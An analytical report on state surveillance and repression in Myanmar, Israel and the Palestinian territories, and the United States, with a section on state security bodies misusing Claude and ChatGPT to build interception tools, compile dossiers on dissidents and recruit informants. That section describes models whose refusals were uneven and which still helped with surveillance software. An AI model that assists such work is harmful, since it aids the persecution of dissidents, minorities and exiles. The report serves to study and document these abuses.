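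Officers and nationalist monks also spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, where a ranking system that favours posts likely to get a reaction could carry it further. UN investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for spreading hate, but that independent study was still needed to establish how far posts had led to violence. Facebook commissioned its own assessment that year. Such amplification incites people against a group rather than identifying individuals.

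Since the coup of February 2021, Myanmar's army has used newer tools, mainly against political opponents. In March 2024 it introduced the Person Scrutinisation and Monitoring System (PSMS), which runs on computers at checkpoints, hotels and other public places. According to Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar*, the system compares a traveller's identity card or face with a central database. It can therefore check travellers who carry no identification.

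Mon News' *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents* reports on an official order to offices in Mandalay Region and southern Shan State, which confirmed that the authorities use the system to arrest deserters, fugitives and revolutionary activists. Fulcrum's *Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism* describes how checks increased around the elections of December 2025 and January 2026, when officers also made people unlock their phones. In BNI's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system*, residents said the scanners had led to extortion as well as arrests.

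The army claimed that the system had flagged 1,657 "fugitives" between 7 March and 21 May 2025, about 22 a day, and that police arrested them. "Fugitives" includes ordinary criminals as well as dissidents, so the figure doesn't show how many of the arrests were political. Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026) reports a February 2026 warning from the Spring Revolution Database, an opposition project, that the system was targeting 50,000 people. That appears to be the number of people on file, not the number arrested. The project also says that the face-recognition data came from Huawei and the software from Russia, but other accounts mention only Chinese camera networks.

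The conflict monitor ACLED links the system to a broader pattern in 2026. ACLED's *State repression increases under Myanmar military’s new leadership* reports that targeted arrests and abductions, including forced recruitment, are most common in the regions around Yangon and Mandalay that the army tightly controls. Officers there also check household guests overnight, an old method that still works without software.

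The authorities say the PSMS is used to catch fugitives, and before the vote they said it would also keep the elections safe. The army described its 2017 campaign as a response to attacks by Rohingya militants on police posts. Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army at the time, is now president.

The legal case for persecution is strongest for the Rohingya. The UN investigators found persecution in 2018, and in November 2024 the ICC prosecutor applied for a warrant to arrest Min Aung Hlaing for deporting and persecuting them. The case is less settled for people the PSMS has caught since the coup. A separate UN team has found ample signs of a widespread and systematic attack on civilians, and an activist whom the army jails for opposing it would count as targeted on political grounds, though a deserter might not. Mizzima's *HRM submission to UN says Myanmar junta building ‘digital dictatorship’*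 reports a warning from Human Rights Myanmar that electronic identity cards could lead to "algorithmic repression" of ethnic minorities. The warning is a prediction, but a reasonable one given the history of the Rohingya cards.

### Israel and the Palestinian territories

Israel uses identification systems in the occupied West Bank and target-generation systems in Gaza, and they raise different legal questions.

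In 2023 Amnesty International described a system called Red Wolf at checkpoints in the West Bank city of Hebron. A camera scans each Palestinian who approaches, and the software compares the face with a database that holds only Palestinians. It then shows soldiers whether to let the person through, and it adds any face that is not already in the database. Soldiers on patrol also use a phone app, Blue Wolf, to add and look up people. The evidence comes largely from residents and from soldiers who served there. The army says it carries out necessary security operations and tries to limit the disruption to Palestinians' lives. Israeli settlers in the same city are not scanned at these checkpoints, so the system sorts people by group more openly than any of the Iranian or Russian tools.

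Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes four tools that the Israeli army used in Gaza after Hamas and other armed groups attacked Israel in October 2023. One tracks mobile phones to monitor evacuation. The Gospel lists buildings to attack. Lavender rates people by their suspected links to armed groups, and "Where's Daddy?" is meant to detect when a target is in a particular place, so that the army can strike there.

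Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's April 2024 investigation, *‘Lavender’*, which relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man.

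According to Nover in *Israel's lethal AI*, the officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10 percent. If that held for the whole list, some 3,700 people on it had little or no connection with an armed group. Many mistakes came from phones that had changed hands. An officer quoted by Common Dreams said that a marked man might have given his phone to a son or a stranger, and the army would then bomb the new owner at home. According to Fortune (2024), the army also reportedly accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 bystanders for each junior operative. That limit mattered more to the death toll than the error rate did, because the strikes would have killed large numbers of civilians even if the list had been perfectly accurate.

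The Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. In a statement quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it says analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of every target. It has not denied that Lavender exists. The two sides could be describing the same software, since their dispute is about what the analysts did. A program that ranks people is a decision aid if analysts examine each name properly, and something close to a kill list if they spend 20 seconds on it.

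*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, accepts that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the systems, but concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. Microsoft has reviewed how the Israeli military uses its cloud services, but a supplier has only partial information.

To prove that any of this was persecution, a prosecutor would have to show that the army picked people, or discounted the lives of those around them, because they were Palestinian. The laws of war allow an army to attack enemy fighters, and Lavender was used to identify suspected members of armed groups. Officers may have committed war crimes if they approved names carelessly or accepted far too many civilian deaths for the military gain, but war crimes do not require a discriminatory motive. The reported practice of checking only a target's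 sex is some evidence that officers were indifferent to who died, but it is weaker evidence of a discriminatory motive.

ICC judges have found reasonable grounds to believe that persecution took place in Gaza, but based on other conduct. Their November 2024 warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant concern the denial of food, water, medicine and electricity to civilians. Israel rejects the accusations and the court's jurisdiction. The West Bank face scans are closer to persecution in how they select people, since being Palestinian is enough to be scanned, and the dispute is over whether the harm is severe enough. A delay at a checkpoint would not qualify by itself, but critics see the scans as part of a much wider system of restrictions.

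### United States

A government may detain and deport people who have no right to be in the country, so American immigration enforcement has a lawful purpose. The disputes are about how Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) finds people, who else it catches in the process, and whether the administration has used immigration law to punish people for their opinions.

ICE finds many of its targets with ELITE, a data-fusion tool from the American software company Palantir. The tool can map potential deportation targets, compile a file on each and score how likely an address is to be current. Its data come from government databases, commercial data brokers and the open internet. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) recounts these details, which the news site 404 Media reported from internal documents in January 2026. Agents in the field also carry Mobile Fortify,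 a phone app that searches several government databases for a person's face.

ICE used the face-recognition app heavily during an operation in Minnesota in early 2026. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) argues that such scans reach citizens as well as immigrants and fall hardest on Black migrants. By June, ICE wanted to give the technology to thousands of police officers. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) criticises the plan.

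ICE has analysed voter records in bulk and plans to load the results into ELITE, according to *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026). The agency already runs 12 AI applications and is building a common data layer beneath its enforcement systems, according to *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026). Records can also move between agencies. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court papers from a Maine lawsuit, brought by people who had observed ICE at work, that show how ICE's data on a person can feed into border screening.

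The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, describes ELITE much more modestly, as a tool that produces "normalized address data" and is not supposed to be the main basis for any legally significant decision. This description keeps ELITE out of the "high impact" category, which would bring stricter oversight. But officers have testified under oath that they also use it to find "target rich" areas, where many people may have some connection to immigration. Selecting neighbourhoods this way resembles the US Army's use of block maps in 1942 more than a search for a named person. The sworn testimony is better evidence of how ELITE is used than the department's label, though little is public about the tool's accuracy or the checks officers make before an arrest.

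In 2025 the administration also revoked visas and moved to deport students and academics who had supported Palestinian rights or criticised Israel. Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident and recent Columbia University graduate, was among the first people agents arrested. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025), university associations allege that the government ran a programme called "Catch and Revoke", which used AI to search social media for such views.

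The trial evidence suggests a less automated process. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional*, officials built reports on protesters from tips by two pro-Israel groups, Canary Mission and Betar U.S. AI may have helped with the searches, but activists with a website could produce a usable list of names without it.

The government relied on provisions of the Immigration and Nationality Act that let the secretary of state revoke visas and seek to deport someone whose presence could harm foreign policy. Its witnesses denied that there was any policy of deporting people for their ideology, according to GBH's *Judge finds Trump administration unconstitutionally targeted noncitizens over Gaza war protests* (2025).

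The courts have mostly sided with the critics so far. In the *Deportation Ruling* (2025), Judge William Young held that two cabinet secretaries had deliberately acted together to chill the free speech of non-citizens. He found that the officials had targeted a handful of people, which was enough to frighten the rest, but he agreed with the government that there was no plan to remove everyone with pro-Palestinian views. On 22 January 2026 he declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, an appeals court has suspended the part of the order that would have helped the associations' members challenge changes to their immigration status. Both sides have appealed, and the AAUP (2026), the professors' association that leads the case, filed its response in August.

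On 29 August 2026 a federal court in California went further and held the legal provisions themselves unconstitutional in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026). If higher courts agree, the government will lose its main legal basis for such cases.

None of these rulings is about persecution. The students' cases come closest, because officials chose people for their political opinions and some of them lost their liberty. But targeting a handful of people falls far short of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, and American judges have been able to order remedies. In the wider enforcement campaign, the authorities select people mainly by immigration status, which is not a protected ground. Race and national origin are protected, so evidence that agents choose whom to scan by skin colour would strengthen the critics' case considerably, though they would still have to prove the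 other elements of persecution.

### What the cases share and where they differ

| Case | What ties a person to a record | Why the person is selected | Is it persecution? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran | Number plate, phone, perhaps face | Uncovered hair, protest | Yes, according to UN investigators |
| Russia | Face | Protest | Not shown |
| Myanmar, Rohingya | Identity papers, household lists | Ethnicity | Yes, according to UN investigators |
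| Myanmar since 2021 | Identity card, face | Opposition, desertion | Unsettled |
| Israel, West Bank | Face | Being Palestinian | Disputed |
| Israel, Gaza | Phone and other intelligence | Suspected militancy | Disputed |
| US, immigration raids | Address, face | Immigration status | Not shown |
| US, student visas | Online posts, tips | Political opinion | Not shown |

All five governments depend on records collected for other purposes, such as vehicle registration, phone service or voting. The new software mostly makes it faster to identify someone from a face or a number plate. There is much less evidence that AI decides whom to target. Lavender is the main exception, though the military disputes the account. Elsewhere, much of the selection depends on informants, activists' lists and officers' judgement, as it did in Xinjiang.

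The clearest cases of persecution do not always involve the most sophisticated systems. UN investigators reached their firmest conclusions about Iran, where a volunteer typing in a number plate can start the process, and about the Rohingya, whom Myanmar's army found with little more than lists and maps. The best-known case in Russia ended in a fine, although Russia's cameras were probably more advanced than the tools used in Iran or against the Rohingya.

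The harm from a mistake also varies widely, so a 10 percent error rate that would be a nuisance in one country would be a catastrophe in another. An Iranian driver may get a warning meant for someone else, a traveller in Myanmar may go to jail, and a family in Gaza may die because a phone changed hands.

The people affected also have different forms of recourse. American students have won in US courts, at least for now. Glukhin won at the European Court of Human Rights, but Russians arrested today cannot apply to that court. Iranians and the Rohingya depend on international investigators, whom their governments have kept out. These investigators can collect evidence but cannot free anyone.

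## How state security bodies have used commercial language models

Most of what outsiders know about security bodies' use of commercial language models comes from the American companies Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both ban customers who break their usage policies, and they publish reports on some of those customers, based largely on what the customers asked the model to do.

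The most detailed source is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Its surveillance chapter covers operations that the company stopped between January and July 2026. The users were state-aligned groups and contractors from China, Iran and West Africa, as well as companies that sell surveillance to governments. Most used Claude to write software or analyse information about people, and one used it to help recruit informants.

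### Building the tools

One customer used Claude to build a national interception system for Mali. Anthropic thinks the customer was probably an independent consultant in Bamako, the capital, working with the state intelligence service. The customer designed the platform, Lakana 360, to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can also recognise a voice after the speaker changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or a VPN, infer secret meetings, and match people against the national biometric registry. It can generate an intelligence dossier from any phone number.

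Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. The consultant had that requirement removed from the component that writes the dossiers, so officers do not have to cite any legal authority to use the platform. The consultant used Claude for the engineering, but the platform runs a language model on local machines, so it stayed in place after Anthropic banned the consultant.

Lakana 360 covers everyone with a phone, so it is surveillance rather than persecution, and Anthropic gives no example of the agency using it to select a person. The danger comes from the customer, because the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, both cited by Anthropic, have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society.

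The Iranian tools are more clearly aimed at particular people. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit, based in Qom, used Claude for its engineering work. Its main product was a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-time lookup tool, that collected the identities of social network users in bulk. The unit also built software to unmask users of a messaging service, find the person behind a phone number, and file mass complaints on Telegram.

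Most of these are tools for identifying the person behind a username or phone number. Both units' work fed into a case-management system called Arman. Each person's file in Arman holds their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab labelled "action". The second unit used Claude to build a web interface for Arman from its source code.

Anthropic found other Iranian users doing similar work. One designed parts of a domestic mass-surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. Another, whom Anthropic does not connect to a particular agency, built spyware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. This user disguised some of them as tools for getting around censorship, which would attract people who want to escape the state's filters.

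### Doing the analyst's work

Several Chinese users had Claude do the kind of work that had taken so many officials in Xinjiang.

One group of accounts, which Anthropic believes is linked to an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government, produced dossiers on religious leaders and Chinese diaspora figures across Asia. The targets included senior Catholic cardinals, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned as an "evil cult". Some targets were private citizens, including an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

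The operator gave Claude material in several languages and had it fill in Chinese templates. Each template covered the target's China-related activities, scandals and "grab handles", a Communist Party term for leverage that officials can exploit. The operator also collected birthplaces, immigration dates and the floor plans of religious buildings.

Anthropic reports that this unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. This claim is hard to check because the company does not explain how it learned the size of the earlier staff, or whether an "investigation" means a full dossier or a few lines in a daily digest.

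The users of three more Chinese accounts worked on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. A user in a municipal cyber police unit connected Claude to a government surveillance database and generated daily reports on politically sensitive incidents.

A second user got Claude to write guidance that named 10 private citizens for "control". Its categories of measures included stopping people from filing petitions, summoning them for a coercive "talk", and closely monitoring their movements and messages. Of the published cases, this one comes closest to a language model writing a list of people for the police to act against. However, Anthropic calls the user a police academy student in one passage and a police academic in another, so the document may have been an exercise. Anthropic reports no evidence that the police acted on it.

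The third account belonged to a local state security bureau, which used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents and human rights organisations abroad. The briefings described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism. The bureau also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers this scouting of overseas events the most serious part of the case. The bureau then wrote a manual of its methods, which is better evidence of routine use than any single briefing because it suggests the bureau expected to keep using the tool.

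Another Chinese operation, probably run by a contractor for government clients, had Claude score foreign news articles by political sensitivity and rewrite them as briefings for officials. Some briefings recommended enforcement measures that only a state could carry out. The system processed 15 to just over 30 articles a day. One person could read that many, so the system saved labour but did not extend monitoring beyond what a human team could do.

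In Iran, the organisation that built the interface for Arman also analysed 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. This is a rare case of AI helping to select people, but Anthropic does not make clear how much of the selection Claude did and how much the operators did. The organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. An Iran-linked user who profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora started from an existing list, so Claude added detail about people who had already been selected.

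Companies also build such systems to sell. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it connects to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each poster's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each. The platform sorted people in Iran and the Gulf into six groups, such as clerical, military and diaspora, and separated supporters of the government from opponents. The product was meant to infer who opposes the government because no register lists those people.

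Some profiling served propaganda instead. Anthropic links one account, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The account's user compiled files on members of the European Parliament, journalists, and UN experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. The Emirati police pose little threat to these people, and Anthropic classes the case as an influence operation.

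### Recruiting informants in Syria

The operation against Uyghurs in Syria went furthest beyond desk work. It mainly targeted Uyghur armed units that had recently joined the new Syrian army and that China regards as terrorists. The user, who worked in Chinese and could not speak Arabic, wanted to recruit people with access to those units and offered to pay them for information.

The user collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels with other software. According to Anthropic, Claude then turned them into structured records in Chinese, including profiles of people who might be open to pressure because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The user also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang. Only someone who can call on the security services inside China can make much use of those family ties as leverage.

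The recruitment attempt lasted several days. Claude scored the candidates by how approachable they seemed, drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert to check whether the messages sounded convincing. Finally, it formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handover to a case officer. Anthropic does not report whether anyone agreed to inform.

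Many states recruit informants inside armed groups they consider dangerous, and China could describe this operation as counter-terrorism. The user's other work is harder to defend that way. The user also located Uyghur businesses in Syria and planned a campaign of mass complaints and bot activity against exiled Uyghur journalists, notably at the *Uyghur Post*. These shopkeepers and journalists share an ethnicity with the armed units but are not fighters.

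### Proposals and working systems

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk travelled. The proposal did not define that category, and the system may never have existed.

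The proposed tool would apply the Xinjiang platform's approach to travel, with ethnicity as an explicit criterion. The user asked only for a proposal, not for code. The document is good evidence of what someone thought a Chinese agency might want, but OpenAI could not establish what technology the user had in mind or whether any agency used such a tool.

The same is true of several other OpenAI cases. One user wanted project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six foreign social media platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another user, who asked for an outline of a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", the Chinese police term for people on a watchlist. OpenAI concluded in its 2025 report that its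 Chinese cases appeared to involve individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it. The bureau manual that Anthropic found a year later suggests that this was changing in at least some offices.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT mainly to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", which are covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. According to these reports, 300 people worked on such campaigns in the user's province. They filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts closed, impersonated dissidents online and published their personal details. They also worked offline, in one case posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law.

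These operations seem to have been real, but ChatGPT only edited the user's reports about them. According to those reports, the police had installed Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own machines for monitoring, profiling and translation.

The main cases therefore differ a lot in how far they got:

| Case | What the user got from the model | How far it went |
| --- | --- | --- |
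| Interception platform, Mali | Working software | Deployed |
| Firefox extension, Iran | Working software | Used to collect identities |
| Religious dossiers, China | Finished files | Routine production |
| Ten citizens, China | A finished document | No evidence of police action |
| Informants, Syria | Profiles and messages | Contact with targets, outcome unknown |
| Profiling platform, S2T | Sorted posts, fake personas | Pilot |
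| Uyghur travel warnings, China | A proposal | No evidence of a working system |
| "Key persons" monitoring, China | General advice | No evidence of a working system |

### What the models refused

Both companies forbid this kind of work, and their models refused some of it. In the clearest example, Claude refused the two Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software.

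This is probably because the two kinds of request look different. Someone who asks for a file on a named dissident's beliefs and contacts has more or less stated the purpose. A request to fix a browser extension or build a web form for a database looks like ordinary programming work. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone", where the same request could be innocent or abusive depending on context.

That explanation does not fully account for the Malian case. Anthropic mentions no refusals there, even though a system for intercepting a whole country's phone calls is hard to mistake for ordinary business software, especially when the customer wants the warrant check removed. The pattern is also worrying because a refused dossier would have described only one person, while a finished tool can help produce thousands of dossiers and keeps working after the company closes the account.

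Refusals were also uneven within single cases. Claude declined to help the recruiter in Syria with covert interrogation or mass-producing fake personas, but it helped with the recruitment itself. It refused to write a weekly "stability maintenance" report, but the same user still obtained the guidance on 10 citizens. It never resisted the state security bureau's requests over many sessions. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian user who built spyware, but the safeguards were less reliable on the rest of the project.

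OpenAI's models have likewise refused some requests and helped with others. In October 2025 the law enforcement user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. OpenAI reports that the model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked ChatGPT to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, and it did. The refusal denied the user some help but did not stop the campaign. The editing probably made little difference to the campaign, and it gave OpenAI's investigators much of their evidence.

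In the 2026 cases, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, an exiled dissident known online as Teacher Li. It answered the request for a system to monitor "key persons" with about 500 words on storing and managing data, and OpenAI stresses that the answer contained no ideas for collecting it. This was at most a partial refusal, because a surveillance system also needs to store data. When earlier users asked who funded a critical account on X and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not include the answers. OpenAI doesn't present this as a refusal. A user who had attached leaked records might have learned more.

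These cases do not establish a refusal rate, because the companies have not published how many such requests they receive and the figure of nine out of ten comes from one user. The published cases may make the models look worse than they are, because a user whose requests are refused at once leaves little to investigate, or better than they are, because nobody can count the users whom the companies failed to notice. The users in Anthropic's surveillance cases had the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the pattern may not hold for the more capable Fable and Mythos models, which they did not have.

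### How reliable the companies' accounts are

Almost everything above comes from companies reporting on their own products. They have an interest in appearing vigilant, and OpenAI also uses its reports to argue for what it calls "democratic AI" in competition with China. Outsiders mostly cannot examine the accounts or the conversations. Press coverage provides little independent confirmation, because articles such as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* draw on the companies' own reports.

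Some of the companies' claims are more credible because they are embarrassing. Anthropic gains nothing by admitting that Claude helped build a mass-interception platform, or that a user got past a refusal and obtained a list of citizens to suppress. These admissions are better evidence than the companies' assurances that they have since improved their safeguards.

A few details also have outside support. The S2T case closely matches a company brochure that Forbidden Stories found in leaked Colombian military files and reported on in 2023. Both companies' reports identify Li Ying as a target. Anthropic found the cyber police monitoring his account, and OpenAI found two separate sets of users trying to harass him.

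OpenAI tried to check the "cyber special operations" reports against public evidence. The user had described spreading a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported in 2023 on a wave of such false death notices. The user had also described creating fake accounts on the social network Bluesky, and investigators found five that impersonated another dissident, Hui Bo, all created on the same day. The investigators could not check what officers had reportedly done offline or the number of staff.

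Those unconfirmed numbers need particular caution, since an official writing to superiors has reason to exaggerate. But in one quite unflattering report, the user stated that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments.

Attribution is weaker in some cases than in others, and the stated confidence levels apply to different claims. In the Syrian case, Anthropic has low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than a state security body itself, but it does not apply that doubt to its view that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government. In the news-scoring case, it has medium confidence that a contractor did the work. A user who can query a government surveillance database almost certainly works with the authorities. Targets that match Beijing's priorities are weaker evidence, because the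 user might be an official, a contractor hoping for a sale or, less plausibly, an enthusiast.

The cases are also a poor guide to how common this use is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and OpenAI calls its Chinese cases a "limited snapshot". According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, OpenAI's October 2026 report concerned propaganda rather than surveillance. OpenAI chose that subject, so the report doesn't show that security bodies had stopped using ChatGPT for surveillance.

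Each company sees only what happens on its own models. In the Syrian case, Anthropic could see the analysis, but the user had collected the messages elsewhere. The Chinese police teams in OpenAI's report did much of their AI work on models that neither company can observe. Customers can also be hard to identify. CyberScoop reports that Chinese AI firms passed their own customers' requests on to Claude, including surveillance footage from a user with likely links to the Chinese military.

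*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) treats Anthropic's report as a rare source of operational detail. Earlier warnings had mostly inferred the danger from what the technology could do. The three researchers work at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society. According to a summary of their commentary, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they also note that the report covers one company over a short period and does not show that the surveillance led to physical attacks. They suspect that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI encounter similar operations, but without a common reporting standard, nobody can compare them.

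### Cheaper work against the same targets

Jacob Klein, who works on threat investigations at Anthropic, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper but does not change who is targeted (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026).

The cases mostly support this. Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong practitioners, Hong Kong democrats and opponents of the Iranian government were targets long before language models existed. The evidence of lower costs is also broadly good, since one consultant did the engineering for a national platform and a user who didn't know Arabic ran a recruitment operation in Syrian dialect. However, Anthropic has not published a comparison with what the same work cost before.

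Klein's claim holds better for groups than for individuals. States have always been willing to pay analysts to study a cardinal or a famous dissident. It is less clear that they would have paid for a file on an instructor at a Falun Gong college. When a file costs almost nothing, nobody has to decide whether that person is worth the expense.

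## How much the technology changes repression

Warnings about AI and repression often merge three effects: lower cost per person watched, more selective repression (a larger share of the people harmed are ones the state was after), and more repression in total. A security service that can compile a file on someone for almost nothing might watch the same people and save money, or it might watch more people. It might also make fewer mistakes about whom to arrest. Repression can become more selective while the total falls, as when police arrest 50 organisers instead of beating a crowd of 5,000.

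It is hard to show that technology causes any of these effects, because governments buy surveillance equipment where they expect trouble and also arrest more people there. Cameras and arrests would rise together even if the cameras had no effect. Researchers therefore look for cases where who got the technology, or when, had little to do with the expected trouble.

### Arrests

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) expects surveillance to lead dictators to make more targeted arrests and provide less welfare. Xu reasons that people who hate the government have good reason to hide it, so the police cannot tell committed opponents from people who merely grumble, and the government tends to buy off everyone with welfare and public services. If surveillance reveals the committed opponents, the government can jail them and spend less on the rest.

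The test case is the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that reached Chinese counties at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the local police got an alert and could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, where they began operating in 2008, 2010 or 2012.

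Xu compares changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in counties with the system) − (change in counties without it)

Comparing each county with its own past removes the influence of permanent differences between counties. Subtracting the change in the comparison counties removes the influence of anything that affected all counties alike, such as a national crackdown. The result is the system's causal effect only if both groups of counties would have changed by the same amount without it.

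Counties with the new cameras jailed about 0.1 more political activists a year than the others. The average was 0.13 per county, so the number nearly doubled. This comes to roughly 63 extra prisoners a year across 660 counties. That figure counts only prisoners in a US congressional commission's database, which surely misses many. The effect remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, although it fell by half in one of the two main models.

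The first phase affected county budgets. Counties with a finished system spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts. The two figures come from different statistical models, and the true effect should lie between them if either model is right. In these counties, welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less per county than elsewhere, and security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more.

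The evidence on arrests is stronger than the evidence on spending. Past arrests did not predict which counties became camera pilots, and before the last wave in 2012 those counties had followed almost the same trend as the rest. For the first phase, Xu identified early finishers by a ministry award for excellent work, which went to about 40 prefectures, so the spending figures may partly reflect ambitious police forces. Oddly, oil-crop output was also about 11 percent lower in the camera counties. Xu takes this as a sign that local governments neglected farming, but the pilot counties may have been urbanising in ways that the controls for farm and factory output missed.

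By 2017 the gap in arrests had closed. Xu suggests that the police had already jailed most dissidents or that people had learned to hide, but the data cannot confirm either explanation. Other counties may also have installed their own cameras by then.

### Protests

Police face recognition came later, and *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether it prevents unrest. The paper uses a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and matches them with local police contracts for face recognition.

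Unrest leads to more police purchases. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, which suggests that the police were reacting to the unrest.

This makes the reverse effect harder to measure, because the best-equipped police forces tend to be the ones with the most trouble. Beraja and colleagues use the weather to get around this. When there is unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out in a given prefecture, and the police cannot control the weather. In simplified form, their model is:

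unrest = a × weather − b × (weather × earlier AI purchases) + other factors

Here "weather" measures how favourable conditions are to unrest. If b is above zero, the same weather produces less unrest where the police own more face-recognition technology. The main estimates were 0.92 for a and 0.23 for b, so a one-standard-deviation increase in the technology reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference.

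Police purchases of face recognition are not close to random in the way the weather is. To check whether places that favor technology are calmer anyway, the researchers looked at face recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools, and found no such effect. The result also barely changed when they accounted for police hiring. These are good checks, but a police force that buys face recognition may also recruit informers or pressure local newspapers, and no variable captures that. The main estimate of b is also only borderline significant, though it becomes firmer with more controls.

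The study does not count arrests, so police may have jailed the organisers, or people may have seen the cameras and stayed at home. If people stayed at home, fewer would be in prison, but they would be no freer. Separate experiments and a national survey show that digital surveillance discourages people from taking part in politics, according to Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), which summarises a talk by Xu.

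Repression also changes the technology, because police spending in China helps develop products that other governments can buy. Companies that won police contracts after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years and became three times as likely to start exporting.

### Killings

*Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) studies a much simpler technology, internet access, during the Syrian civil war. The government could leave the internet on in one region and cut it in another. Gohdes argues that leaving it on let the security services monitor messages and find particular people, especially in areas the regime only partly controlled. Shutdowns made it harder for the opposition to organise, but they also left the government with less information about whom to target, so its violence became less precise.

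The early figures fit this argument. Gohdes (2014) reported in a conference talk that one in four killings was targeted in governorates with full access, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was no access.

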